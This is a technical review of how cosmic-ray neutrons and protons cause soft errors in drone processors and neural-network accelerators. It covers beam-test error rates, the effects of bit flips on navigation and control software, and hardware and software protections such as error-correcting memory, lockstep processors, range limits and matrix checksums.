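Most small drones fly below the usual legal ceiling in Europe and the United States of about 120 metres, where the flux is only about a tenth higher than at ground level. The elevation of the ground matters more, because the ceiling is measured from the ground. A delivery drone on a plateau at 3,000 metres is exposed to roughly ten times the sea-level flux. The 12-kilometre figure applies to large military drones. The MQ-9 Reaper can climb to about 15 kilometres and the RQ-4 Global Hawk to about 18.

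Both flux figures count only neutrons above 10 MeV (million electronvolts). Cecchetto, García Alía and colleagues (2021), in *0.1–10 MeV Neutron Soft Error Rate in Accelerator and Atmospheric Environments*, found that slower neutrons can also contribute significantly to errors in memory built from small transistors. An estimate can therefore be too low if the test beam contained none of these slower neutrons.

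### Years of exposure in a minute

A laboratory would have to wait thousands of years for a single error at the natural neutron flux, so most of the neutron tests below used ChipIR, a beam at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) describes how an accelerator fires protons at a tungsten target, which releases neutrons. A second block of material adjusts the neutrons' energies to resemble those of neutrons in the atmosphere. The beam is up to a billion times as intense as the natural flux at ground level, so one minute in it can equal more than 1,800 years of natural exposure.

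During a test, the chip repeatedly runs the same program on inputs with known answers. A computer outside the beam compares each output with the correct one and counts every difference as silent data corruption. If the chip stops responding, a watchdog timer restarts it and records a detected unrecoverable error.

The result can be scaled down to the natural flux because soft errors do no cumulative damage, and the chance that a neutron causes an error therefore does not depend on how many came before. The beam must be weak enough that two errors rarely occur in the same run, since that would almost never happen in nature. In the GAP8 test described next, fewer than one run in 2,000 went wrong.

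### Chips small enough for a drone

The GAP8, the microcontroller on the Crazyflie nano-drone, had a cross-section close to the illustrative one. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2022), in *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform*, ran five programs on it in the ChipIR beam. The average cross-section for silent errors and crashes together was 1.34 × 10⁻⁹ cm². At sea level that means one failure in about 57 million hours. (They write 66.6 million, which does not follow from their own figures.)

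One of the programs was a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its rate of silent errors was 3.2 times the average, because it kept the chip's cores and memory busier than the other programs did. But 96% of these errors were "tolerable", meaning the network's scores changed but it still identified the digit correctly. That leaves at most about one wrong digit in 750 million hours at sea level. In some silent errors, a single neutron also made the program run for much longer or shorter than normal.

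The high share of tolerable errors may not carry over to drones. A network that reads digits outputs only the highest-scoring digit, so small changes in the other scores don't show in its output. When a network outputs a speed or a steering angle instead, every change in that value reaches the flight controller.

Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024), in *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*, tested networks closer to that second kind. They ran four networks that control the joints of simulated walking, running and hopping robots on Google's Coral Edge TPU, a two-watt accelerator that performs four trillion 8-bit operations a second. The network with the highest error rate would have 176 errors in a billion hours at sea level, 114 of them silent and 62 of them crashes. This corresponds to a cross-section of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ cm², ten times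 the GAP8's average. After most silent errors, the simulated robot either failed or moved differently from normal.

Bodmann and colleagues compare this rate with the car industry's safety standard, which limits critical devices to 10 failures per billion hours. The Coral's rate of 176 errors per billion hours is almost 18 times that limit, but for drones near the ground it still amounts to fewer than two errors a year across the whole example fleet.

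The error rate also depends on the network. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the same chip running vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare every patch with all the others. The larger of two standard versions was right 97% of the time, against 93% for the smaller one, but it had 5.3 times as many silent errors. A drone maker who picks the more accurate network may therefore get more errors from radiation.

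Few of these errors changed the final classification, except those in the first step, which turns the image into patches. Between 15% and 20% of the silent errors there led to a wrong class. That step is a tiny part of the computation, so repeating it as a check would add little to the total.

The Coral accelerator cannot work without a host computer, which in both tests was a Raspberry Pi that the researchers kept out of the beam. In flight, neutrons strike both the accelerator and the host. Coelho and colleagues note that the driver software runs on the host, which helps explain why they saw so few crashes. The figures for silent errors are therefore more useful to a drone designer than those for crashes.

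### GPUs and error-correcting memory

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) tested two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the K40 (Kepler generation) and the V100 (Volta generation), and found that crashes outnumbered silent errors in every configuration. They attribute this to the frequent exchanges between the GPU and the CPU, where a fault can crash the whole program. They published only relative rates to protect commercial information, so their results cannot go into the formula above.

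A single neutron often corrupted many numbers at once. A GPU runs its work in groups of 32 threads, and a fault in the circuit that schedules a group can spoil the output of all 32. This matters for simulated fault injection, in which researchers flip bits in software. The team compared simulations of single flipped bits with a mix of more complex faults that closely matched the beam results. The single-bit simulations underestimated the share of silent errors that changed what an object detector found, by a factor of 3.5 with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 with 32-bit numbers.

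The GPU tests also measured the effect of error-correcting memory, which in these cards can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, by Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, compares the error rates with correction on and off. Correction reduced silent errors to between 10% and 40% of their rate without it, but crashes rose by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4. When the memory detects two flipped bits, it stops the program instead of letting it continue with a wrong number. On a drone, fewer silent errors are usually worth the extra program crashes, provided the flight controller can keep the drone under control while the companion computer restarts.

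It is less clear whether correction also reduces "critical" errors, those that change the detected object or class. With the old object detector YOLOv1 on the Kepler card, correction cut silent errors to about a fifth, but the critical share of them rose from 8% to 61%. Critical errors therefore did not fall, since there were about 12 with correction for every 8 without it. Correction had mainly removed errors that the network would have tolerated anyway.

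Error correction can reduce the number of critical errors, judging by Gnad and colleagues' own figures, although they conclude that it cannot. By the same multiplication, it cut critical errors to between about a seventh and a nineteenth for three vision transformers on a newer GPU of the Ampere generation, which NVIDIA's Orin modules also use. Even on the Kepler card, it cut them by more than half for the two other networks.

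These results concern memory inside the GPU chip, such as its caches. On the Kepler card, the researchers kept the beam narrow enough to miss the separate main memory. The results are therefore little guide to how often radiation corrupts data in the Orin NX's separate memory chips, for which NVIDIA lists no error correction.

### Errors that last

A soft error can corrupt many answers in a row if it affects something the chip keeps using. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) recorded an example in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*. Their chip, a Zynq UltraScale+, combines an FPGA with Arm processor cores, as does the Zynq-7020 on an earlier drone computer. A machine-learning accelerator in the FPGA sorted photographs into ten classes while Linux ran on the Arm cores. A cyclotron in Kraków irradiated the board with 20 to 58 MeV protons.

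Processing stopped seven times. Restarting the program was enough twice, and the other five times the operators had to reboot, reset or power-cycle the board. Two other times, the accelerator kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer of these episodes, it classified 61 images correctly and then labeled the next 39 as birds, although the test contained no birds. Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program reported no error, and the power readings were normal.

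The false bird detections continued for about 0.9 seconds, until the FPGA's scheduled reload. A drone flying at 10 m/s would cover about nine metres in that time. A watchdog that checks only whether outputs arrive on time would not have detected the errors. The next run failed to start, so it is unknown whether the reload removed the fault.

All nine events happened under a wide beam that covered the board's main memory and other parts as well as the processor, and none under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. The memory is a likely cause because it had no error correction, but the wide-beam runs all came later, when the board had absorbed more radiation. Memon and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the memory was responsible. They do cite a neutron test in which a Jetson module also showed lasting output errors when its main memory was in the beam.

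Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, ran a larger image classifier on a chip of the same family in a neutron beam. According to Memon and colleagues' summary, 2,932 of the 5,985 runs ended in silent corruption, but only 46 of those changed the predicted class. Nearly half the runs were corrupted because the beam was so intense, so that share doesn't show how often corruption would occur in normal use. The proportion of corrupted runs that changed the class is still informative.

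Software also affects how often failures occur. Anderson, Leavitt and Wirthlin reported no processor crashes in *Neutron Radiation Beam Results for the Xilinx UltraScale+ MPSoC*, while another team recorded 68 failures on a board running Linux. Earlier work had found that Linux makes interruptions more frequent but has little effect on silent errors. Companion computers generally run Linux, so tests without it may make them look more dependable than they are.

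### Proton tests made for space

Many tests of powerful chips use protons, because their sponsors want to fly the chips on satellites. Google tested its Trillium TPU, a data-centre accelerator, for this purpose by running a transformer network on it in a beam of 67 MeV protons. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports one silent error for every 14 to 20 rad of absorbed radiation.

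Converting this for use in the atmosphere takes two steps. The first is to turn the dose per error into a cross-section. One rad in this beam corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, and dividing one error by the number of protons per square centimetre needed to cause it gives 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm². The second is to assume that a neutron is as likely as a proton to cause an error. This is a reasonable first estimate for fast particles, since both flip bits mainly by hitting a nucleus, but it is less accurate at low energies. Google's protons slowed down in a heatsink before they reached the chip, and some in the Zynq test started at only 20 MeV.

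A chip's error rate depends heavily on where it operates. In Google's proposed orbit, with an estimated 150 rad a year, a Trillium chip would make about nine silent errors a year. At sea level, the same chip would make one roughly every 1,200 years.

The table applies the formula to each measured cross-section for the example fleet's 10 million flying hours:

| Chip and program | Beam | Cross-section (cm²) | Errors at sea level | Errors at 12 km |
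|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP8, average of five programs | Neutrons | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.17 | 80 |
| GAP8, digit network | Neutrons | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 | 150 |
| Coral Edge TPU, worst robot network | Neutrons | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 | 810 |
| Zynq UltraScale+, image classifier, wide beam | Protons | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.07 | 30 |
| Trillium TPU, silent errors only | Protons | 6–9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8–1.2 | 360–540 |

These rows can't be used to rank the chips, because the Coral test counted any change in the output, while the Zynq test counted only a changed class or an interruption. The Zynq figure is also based on only nine events. Two of those were wrong answers, so the statistical uncertainty in the rate of wrong answers spans a factor of about 30.

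The table contains no Jetson, although both the racing drone and the forest drone carry one. NASA's *NVidia Jetson TX2 SEE Test Report* describes a 2018 test of the older TX2 with 200 MeV protons. Loureiro Coelho, Fernandes Dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiation-Induced Effects on Embedded GPUs Executing Large Machine Learning Models*, describe tests of the same module with protons and heavy ions. The heavy ions caused no latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that can destroy it. This is reassuring for drones because heavy ions deposit far more charge than the fragments from a neutron strike.

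*Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* reports that the newer AGX Orin module works up to a total dose of about 19,000 rad. That limit matters to satellite builders, but drone makers can ignore it, since even in Google's planned orbit a module would take more than a century to absorb that much. A drone designer needs to know the rate of soft errors, and an estimate for the Orin based on the chips in the table could be off by a factor of ten or more.

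### What a beam cannot show

The error rates in the table show how often programs gave wrong outputs or crashed in beam tests, not how often a drone would have an accident. The programs read digits, classified photographs or controlled simulated robots, and were not connected to a flight controller, which might have ignored a bad command or carried it out. Many of the errors would go unnoticed on a drone, but a few, such as the run of false bird detections, could last long enough to affect the flight.

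A beam also strikes the whole chip, and the experimenters see only the output. They usually cannot tell whether a particle hit the weights, the scheduler or the operating system, so a designer cannot learn from the test alone which part to protect. Simulated fault injection can trace an error from its origin, but its accuracy depends on realistic assumptions about which faults occur, as the GPU results show.

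Flight controllers have received less attention than accelerators. Gava (2023) tested Arm Cortex-M4 and M7 processors in a neutron beam, and the racing drone's flight controller uses an M7 core. But the processors ran an image network in that test, not the code that keeps an aircraft level. A radiation-induced error in that code would reach the motors within milliseconds.

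## What does a flipped bit do to the flight?

Most flipped bits have no effect on a flight, but a few can end it. The outcome depends on which bit flips, where the wrong value enters the software and how long it stays there. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated fault injection, and none from flips aboard a flying drone. The percentages below describe what happens once a bit has flipped, and radiation rarely flips bits near the ground.

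### One weight, 32 bits

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

±(1 + *f*) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

where *f* is a fraction between 0 and 1, and *e* is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out. A weight of 0.5 has *f* = 0 and *e* = 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits adds 128 to *e*, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. None of the other 31 possible flips moves the weight by more than 1. The sign bit turns it into −0.5, the last exponent bit doubles it, and the other exponent bits shrink it towards zero. The highest fraction bit raises it to 0.75, and the rest change it less.

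A flipped bit can do more damage to a number between 1 and 2. The exponent of such a number is 127, or 01111111 in binary, and flipping the first bit gives 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN). NaN is the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error can spread through the rest of the network.

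Storing a weight as an 8-bit integer limits the damage from a flipped bit. If each integer step represents 0.01, flipping the top bit changes the weight by 128 steps, or 1.28, which is the most a single flip can change it. Flipping the next bit changes it by 0.64, and flipping the lowest changes it by 0.01. A flip can't turn the weight into infinity or NaN, because the format has no bit pattern for either.

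### Why most flips disappear

A wrong value does harm only if it reaches the output, and neural networks discard many values along the way, an effect engineers call masking. Many networks apply a function called ReLU after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a corrupted weight makes a sum hugely negative, ReLU turns the sum into zero. A corrupted weight that multiplies a zero from the previous layer usually has no effect. Some networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so an error in a smaller one often vanishes.

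In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) injected 155,000 single bit flips into a network that assigns each pixel of a driving image to a class such as road or sky, and counted how many pixels changed class in ten test images. Flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage.

The network's last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to the score of each of six classes. Because all six biases lie between −1 and 1, flipping the top exponent bit of one makes it extremely large if it is positive, so the network assigns every pixel to its class, or extremely low if it is negative, so the network never chooses that class. From how often each class normally appears, the researchers calculated that such a flip would change 37% of pixels on average, and they measured 34%. The middle layers contributed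 almost nothing to the output, so flips there did little harm unless they produced a NaN.

After conversion to 8-bit integers, flips in the weights had almost no effect outside the first layer. But the standard conversion stores biases as 32-bit integers. A single flip in the upper bits can change a bias enormously, and these flips still changed many pixels.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also removed 99% of the network's parameters, a step called pruning, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each flip then did more damage on average, because few unimportant weights remained to absorb it. However, the pruned network occupies about a hundredth of the memory and so collects about a hundredth as many flips. (They estimate five flips an hour for the full 8-bit network, but the failure rate they cite gives about five per million hours. The ratio between the two networks is unaffected.)

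### Errors inside the accelerator

A flip can also strike the circuits that move data. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, simulated a small neural processor that works alongside a microcontroller. They used Arm's circuit description, which let them flip any of the chip's flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) in any clock cycle. For each of three networks, two that classified images and one that transcribed speech, they injected more than two million faults, one per run.

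The circuits that direct data to the multipliers and decode the weights were the most sensitive. The unit that applies functions such as ReLU takes up almost the same area as the data-directing unit but caused far fewer wrong answers, because later steps masked most of its errors. A circuit's size is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it needs. The ranking also changed with the network, so a chip maker who tests only one network could protect the wrong circuits.

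The chip missed the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard but met the two levels below it. For the chip's smallest version, Tyagi and colleagues set the strictest level's limit at 10⁻¹⁶ wrong answers per run of the network. They report a measured rate below this limit in their introduction and at or above it in their results, but conclude in both that the chip misses the limit. At 0.3 milliseconds per run, the limit is about 1.2 wrong answers per billion hours, so even a chip with several times this error rate would rarely fail on a drone.

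That comparison leaves out part of the risk. Its flip rates include flips caused by alpha particles, which come from traces of radioactive material in the chip and its packaging, but not flips caused by neutrons. Tyagi and colleagues also assumed that error correction protects all the memory.

### From the camera to the motors

The most complete drone study, *MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021), used the MAVBench simulator. The drone's companion computer runs conventional software, with no neural network, that turns depth images into a three-dimensional map, checks for collisions, plans a path and calculates velocity commands. In each of four simulated environments, the team flew 100 missions without faults and 900 in which they flipped one bit in the result of one instruction. A third of the faulty flights had no protection, and the rest used one of two error detectors.

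| Environment | No fault | One flip, unprotected | With Gaussian detector | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 83% | 84.7% |

*Share of missions completed.*

A single flipped bit caused 3 to 10 more missions in every hundred to fail, with the largest increase where obstacles were dense. Some successful flights also took longer, by up to 93%.

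Errors in planning and control did more harm than errors in perception. The map divides space into small cells and marks each as free or occupied. If a flip makes one occupied cell look free, its neighbours still show the obstacle. A waypoint consists of three coordinates and a heading, with no spare copies. If one of these values is wrong, the drone may head in the wrong direction until an obstacle forces it to plan again. Errors in the collision check are an exception among perception errors, because the check condenses the whole map into a warning that can trigger a new plan.

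In their later VAP study, Wan and colleagues found the same pattern. Without protection, 12.2% of simulated drone missions failed after a fault, and faults in planning and control caused failures more than twice as often as faults in perception. They argue that a slightly wrong path is less dangerous for a drone than for a car because the air around a drone is mostly empty. This should help a drone surveying a field more than a drone flying between trees.

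Both MAVFI detectors check the values that one program passes to the next. They use only the sign and exponent bits, since flips in the fraction rarely matter, and measure how much each value has changed since the last message. The Gaussian detector keeps a running average and standard deviation for each value. If a change is too far from the average, the program that produced the value repeats its calculation.

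The autoencoder is a tiny neural network that compresses all these changes into three numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Because it was trained on fault-free flights, it reconstructs unusual combinations badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. This lets it catch a value that looks normal alone but does not fit the others. After an alarm, the system repeats only the control step, which takes 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 289 milliseconds for updating the map. In total, the autoencoder method used at most 0.0062% of computing time, compared with 2.22% for the Gaussian detector.

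Hsiao and colleagues report that the autoencoder recovered up to 100% of the failures. The evidence for full recovery is limited because each fault-free success rate comes from only 100 flights. In the dense environment, chance could shift the rate by about seven percentage points, far more than the difference between the two detectors.

Repeating a calculation also helps only if the fault is gone. Hsiao and colleagues excluded memory faults, reasoning that error correction typically protects the memory of robot computers, including the Jetson TX2 and Xavier. Most of the newer Orin modules lack that protection, so on many current drones a flipped bit could remain in memory and corrupt the repeated calculation as well.

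### One bad frame or one bad weight

A drone that keeps taking new images of its surroundings can correct a brief mistake. Suppose a network produces one wrong command, and the drone accelerates in the wrong direction at 5 m/s² until the next image arrives 33 milliseconds later. It moves off course by only ½ × 5 × 0.033², or about 3 millimetres. The next image shows the drone's actual position, so the next command can correct the error.

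If the command stays wrong for 0.9 seconds, the same acceleration moves the drone two metres off course and leaves it travelling at 4.5 m/s in the wrong direction. The false bird detections that Memon and colleagues recorded lasted about that long. A memory test on the board found no fault, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory.

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) compared brief and lasting faults. In the simpler of its tests, a program had to cross a grid of squares to a goal without entering a trap, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Flips that affected a single step had a negligible effect because later moves made up for the mistake, but flips that stayed in memory affected every later step and did much more harm.

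They then used PEDRA, a drone simulator, where a network chose one of 25 actions for each camera image. They measured how far the drone flew indoors before it hit something, repeating each case 100 times. Flips in the image barely mattered, since they affected a small part of one frame. Flips in the network's intermediate results shortened the flights more, and flips in its weights shortened them the most. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at every position in the image, so one wrong weight corrupts many results in every new frame. The last layer was the most sensitive because it chooses the action directly, with no later layer to mask an error.

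At the same error rate, the drone also flew farther when its weights used a number format with a smaller range. All the weights had 16 bits, but one format used four of them for the whole-number part and another used ten. Flipping the highest of these bits changes a weight by 8 in the first format and by 512 in the second. An engineer can therefore gain some protection just by choosing the smallest range that fits the weights.

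Errors in stored weights also accumulate until the computer reloads a clean copy, so the 2026 paper *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* measures a network's resistance partly by how long it can run between reloads. For a small drone that restarts before every flight, that interval is usually short.

A network that keeps learning during flight can recover from some faults through further training, which a drone that only runs a finished network cannot do. In the grid test, flips early in training did little lasting harm because later training corrected them, but flips near the end left too little time for correction. Bits stuck at 1 were worse than bits stuck at 0, because the weights contained about seven 0s for every 1, so a bit stuck at 0 usually had the right value. Training failed noticeably with 0.2% of bits stuck at 1, but tolerated up to 0.7%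 stuck at 0.

In the 2021 study, Wan and colleagues tested a simple range check for such drones. They recorded the normal range of values in each layer, widened it by 10%, and made the program skip any value outside it. With the check, the simulated drone flew 39% farther under faults, and the running time rose by less than 3%. The check would catch a weight of 10³⁸, but not a wrong value within the normal range.

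Lowering a chip's voltage saves power but makes its memory less reliable, so it can cause bit errors as radiation does. *BERRY* (2023) reports that these errors reduced the flight success of learned navigation, and that training the network to tolerate them restored much of it. The lower voltage then saved 15.6% of flight energy. A network trained this way may also withstand some radiation errors, though low voltage typically flips many bits at once, while a neutron flips only a few.

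### Transformers and language models

Newer robots may use a language model to plan a task and a smaller network, the controller, to carry it out. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected errors into such a system in the video game Minecraft, running each test at least 100 times. At error rates between one bit in ten million and one in a thousand, the controller tolerated errors much better than the language model did. They trace the difference to a few unusually large values inside the language model and to the step that rescales all values together.

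The feedback loop may also contribute. The controller chooses a new action at every step, while the language model generates a new plan only if a subtask is unfinished after 600 steps. A drone that divides the work similarly could follow a bad plan for a long time, even if its controller flew each movement perfectly.

Language models show the same split between many harmless flips and a few disastrous ones. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random errors flipped three in every 10,000 bits of a small 8-bit model's main weights, or roughly 200,000 bits in all. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but in 26 its ability to predict text collapsed. In some of those cases, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse. Quantization limits how much a flip can change a weight, but even that limited change can be harmful.

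Drones have room only for small models, which may be more vulnerable to errors. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that, within a family of models with the same design, a GPU error was more likely to spoil the output of a smaller one. As with pruning, though, a smaller model also needs less memory and computing time, so radiation is less likely to cause an error while it runs.

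These studies measured text or success in a game. Work on vision transformers often tests only image classification, as in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023), whose experiments ran on a server. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that engineers who want to use such results for control must match the faults to the actual device and trace each error into the robot's actions. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) supports this advice. It flipped bits deliberately and found that the size of an error in a robot's individual commands did not predict whether the robot would fail its task.

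### How realistic are the simulations?

A particle can flip more than one bit. In the GPU study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, which simulated errors in an object detector using 32-bit numbers, one flipped bit changed the detections in 2.9% of injections, while random values in a whole group of 32 threads changed them in 50.1%. Both percentages may be too high for ordinary images, because the researchers chose only images in which beam errors had already changed the detections.

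MAVFI used single bit flips, so it may underestimate the damage. The GPU results do not show by how much, because MAVFI's software ran mainly on a CPU. The learned-navigation study errs toward overestimating the damage, since some of its tests corrupted one bit in a thousand, which would be 16,000 bits in a network with a million 16-bit weights. Its results help identify the most sensitive parts of a network, but they do not give the probability that a radiation error causes a crash.

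Both drone studies also assumed that the processor's control logic works correctly. In the Ethos-U55, the circuits that direct the flow of data were among the most sensitive to faults. A fault there could send correct numbers to the wrong place, an error that flipping bits in weights does not reproduce.

The simulated computer also affects the results. MAVFI's main tests used a 165-watt desktop processor, which few drones could carry. With the slower processor of a Jetson TX2, the flight took 322 seconds instead of 115. On a slower computer, a wrong command stays in effect longer, and the longer flight allows more time for errors to occur.

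The drone studies are not fully independent either, because Zishen Wan is an author of MAVFI, VAP and the learned-navigation study, and MAVFI and VAP use the same simulator. Their agreement that planning is more fragile than perception is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from separate teams. The finding may also not apply to drones that process images with neural networks, like the forest drone. MAVFI tested a full chain of programs, but none of them was a neural network, and the learned-navigation study tested only a neural network. Neither study injected faults into a separate flight controller.

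Researchers working on self-driving cars have a more realistic method. The test system in *FaultGene* (2026) connects driving software to a simulated road and flips bits in CPU and GPU registers while the software runs. Each wrong result affects the car's next movement and so what its sensors detect next. A similar test for drones could run the real companion computer and flight controller together, with only the aircraft and its surroundings simulated. It could show whether the flight controller rejects a bad command and how far the drone strays before the software recovers.

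## Which protections against hardware faults work, and what do they cost?

Protection against hardware faults adds weight or uses memory, time or power on every flight, but radiation errors on drones near the ground are very rare. A protection that makes a drone much heavier or slower to react can therefore cause more accidents than it prevents. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, with some from neutron-beam tests and none from drones in flight.

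### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits beside each word of data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, so it needs an eighth more storage. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. When the chip reads the word, it recalculates the check bits. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it and the chip flips it back. If two have flipped, the chip can detect the error but can't correct it.

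Error-correcting memory protects only stored data. If a fault in the arithmetic circuits produces a wrong number, the memory stores that number with valid check bits. In neutron tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, error correction removed errors that affected one number or one line of a matrix, but not those that affected whole blocks of numbers, which may harm a neural network the most.

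Correction also changes why programs crash. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, traced the causes of crashes in two generations of NVIDIA GPU exposed to a neutron beam. Without correction, most crashes came from corrupted memory addresses. Correction cut these crashes by up to 92% on one generation and 98% on the other, but it added crashes whenever the memory detected a double flip. They suggest that a program could read the GPU's error report and fetch the data again instead of crashing. This would suit a drone, because the weights normally stay the same in flight and a clean copy is in storage.

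Software can also reduce the number of bits exposed to faults. In a neutron test of a neural network that processes images on Arm microcontrollers, Gava used a compiler that limited how many registers (the processor's fastest storage cells) some functions could use. This reduced both silent errors and critical faults, but the network took 32% longer to run. Limiting registers is one of the few protections tested with real particles on a drone-class chip.

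### Two or three processors

In lockstep, two identical processors run the same program while a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the system has to repeat the work or stop. With three processors, the system can use the output that at least two of them produce and continue without a pause.

Neither arrangement catches an error that all the copies share. Three computers connected to the racing drone's faulty camera cable would all have received the same corrupted images. A software bug would also affect every copy.

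Lockstep doubles the area of an accelerator. To use less area on the Ethos-U55, Tyagi and colleagues proposed duplicating only the circuits that direct data and decode weights, which had caused the most wrong answers. The multipliers and the circuits that fetch data from memory would get hardened flip-flops. These resist a direct particle strike, but they still store a wrong value that arrives from a neighbouring circuit.

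They calculated that this mix would meet the car industry's strictest safety level with 38% more area. They were not allowed to publish detailed figures for the extra power it would use, so the effect on a drone's battery is unknown.

Only a chip maker can add protections like these, but a drone maker who buys finished chips can put extra computers on the drone or protect the neural network in software.

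### Limits on neuron outputs

The software protection with the lowest overhead replaces implausibly large numbers inside the network. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) describe one version, Ranger, in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. They ran each network on a fifth of its training data and recorded the largest value after each activation function (such as ReLU). They then modified the network to replace anything above that maximum with the maximum. This reduces a value corrupted to 10³⁸, for example, to one that later layers usually tolerate. In one example, a fault changed a car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°.

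In simulations of six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of bit flips that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. It did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults. It required about 0.5% more arithmetic, and the average running time across all the networks rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

The two steering networks tested are a better guide for drones because they output a number instead of a class. In these networks, the share of bit flips that were harmful fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. Nearly all the remaining errors came from one network that calculated its angle in radians, using a function that magnified small errors. Retraining it to output degrees improved its accuracy and its resistance to faults.

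Tighter limits catch more errors but also cut off some correct values. For the retrained network, Chen and colleagues lowered each limit to a value that 99.9% of normal outputs stay below. The share of flips that moved the steering by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, while the average steering error without faults grew from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes another variant that sets out-of-range values to zero, on the reasoning that removing a corrupted number can be better than keeping a large one.

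Like the simpler range check in the simulated drone flights, Ranger misses wrong values within the normal range. It also doesn't help in the last layer, whose values are the output. That layer is usually tiny (0.0047% of the values in one of the classifiers), so running it twice would add almost no computation. Chen and colleagues also assumed that memory was error-corrected and that the control logic worked correctly.

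Range limits look less effective when the simulated faults are more realistic. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of range limit against permanent faults, in which one bit of a GPU circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. Changing values directly in the network made the protections look more effective than injecting the faults into the GPU's instructions. With the second method, Ranger and one other technique increased the share of faults that changed the answer of the network ResNet-18. In another network, up to 47.5% of faults in the registers caused a crash or hang, which no range limit can prevent. These results do not contradict Ranger's results for soft errors, which are a different kind of fault.

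### Checksums on matrix products

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can verify the result without repeating the multiplication. Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. These equal the row sums of the product, 19 + 22 and 43 + 50. If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 114, the product's second row adds up to 157 instead of 93, which reveals the error.

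A second checksum can locate the error. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes one that multiplies each number by its position in the row before adding. Here the plain sum is wrong by 64 and the weighted sum by 128, so the error is in the second column (128 ÷ 64 = 2), and subtracting 64 corrects it. This works for one wrong number in a row, but a GPU fault often corrupts many at once.

*Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020), by Hari, Sullivan and two other NVIDIA researchers, adapts checksums to convolutions, which account for over 90% of the computation in many image networks. The checksums only detect errors, and a second run corrects them. One method adds up all the filters (sets of weights) in a layer before the drone takes off and stores the total as an extra filter. During flight, the extra filter's output should equal the sum of the other filters'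 outputs.

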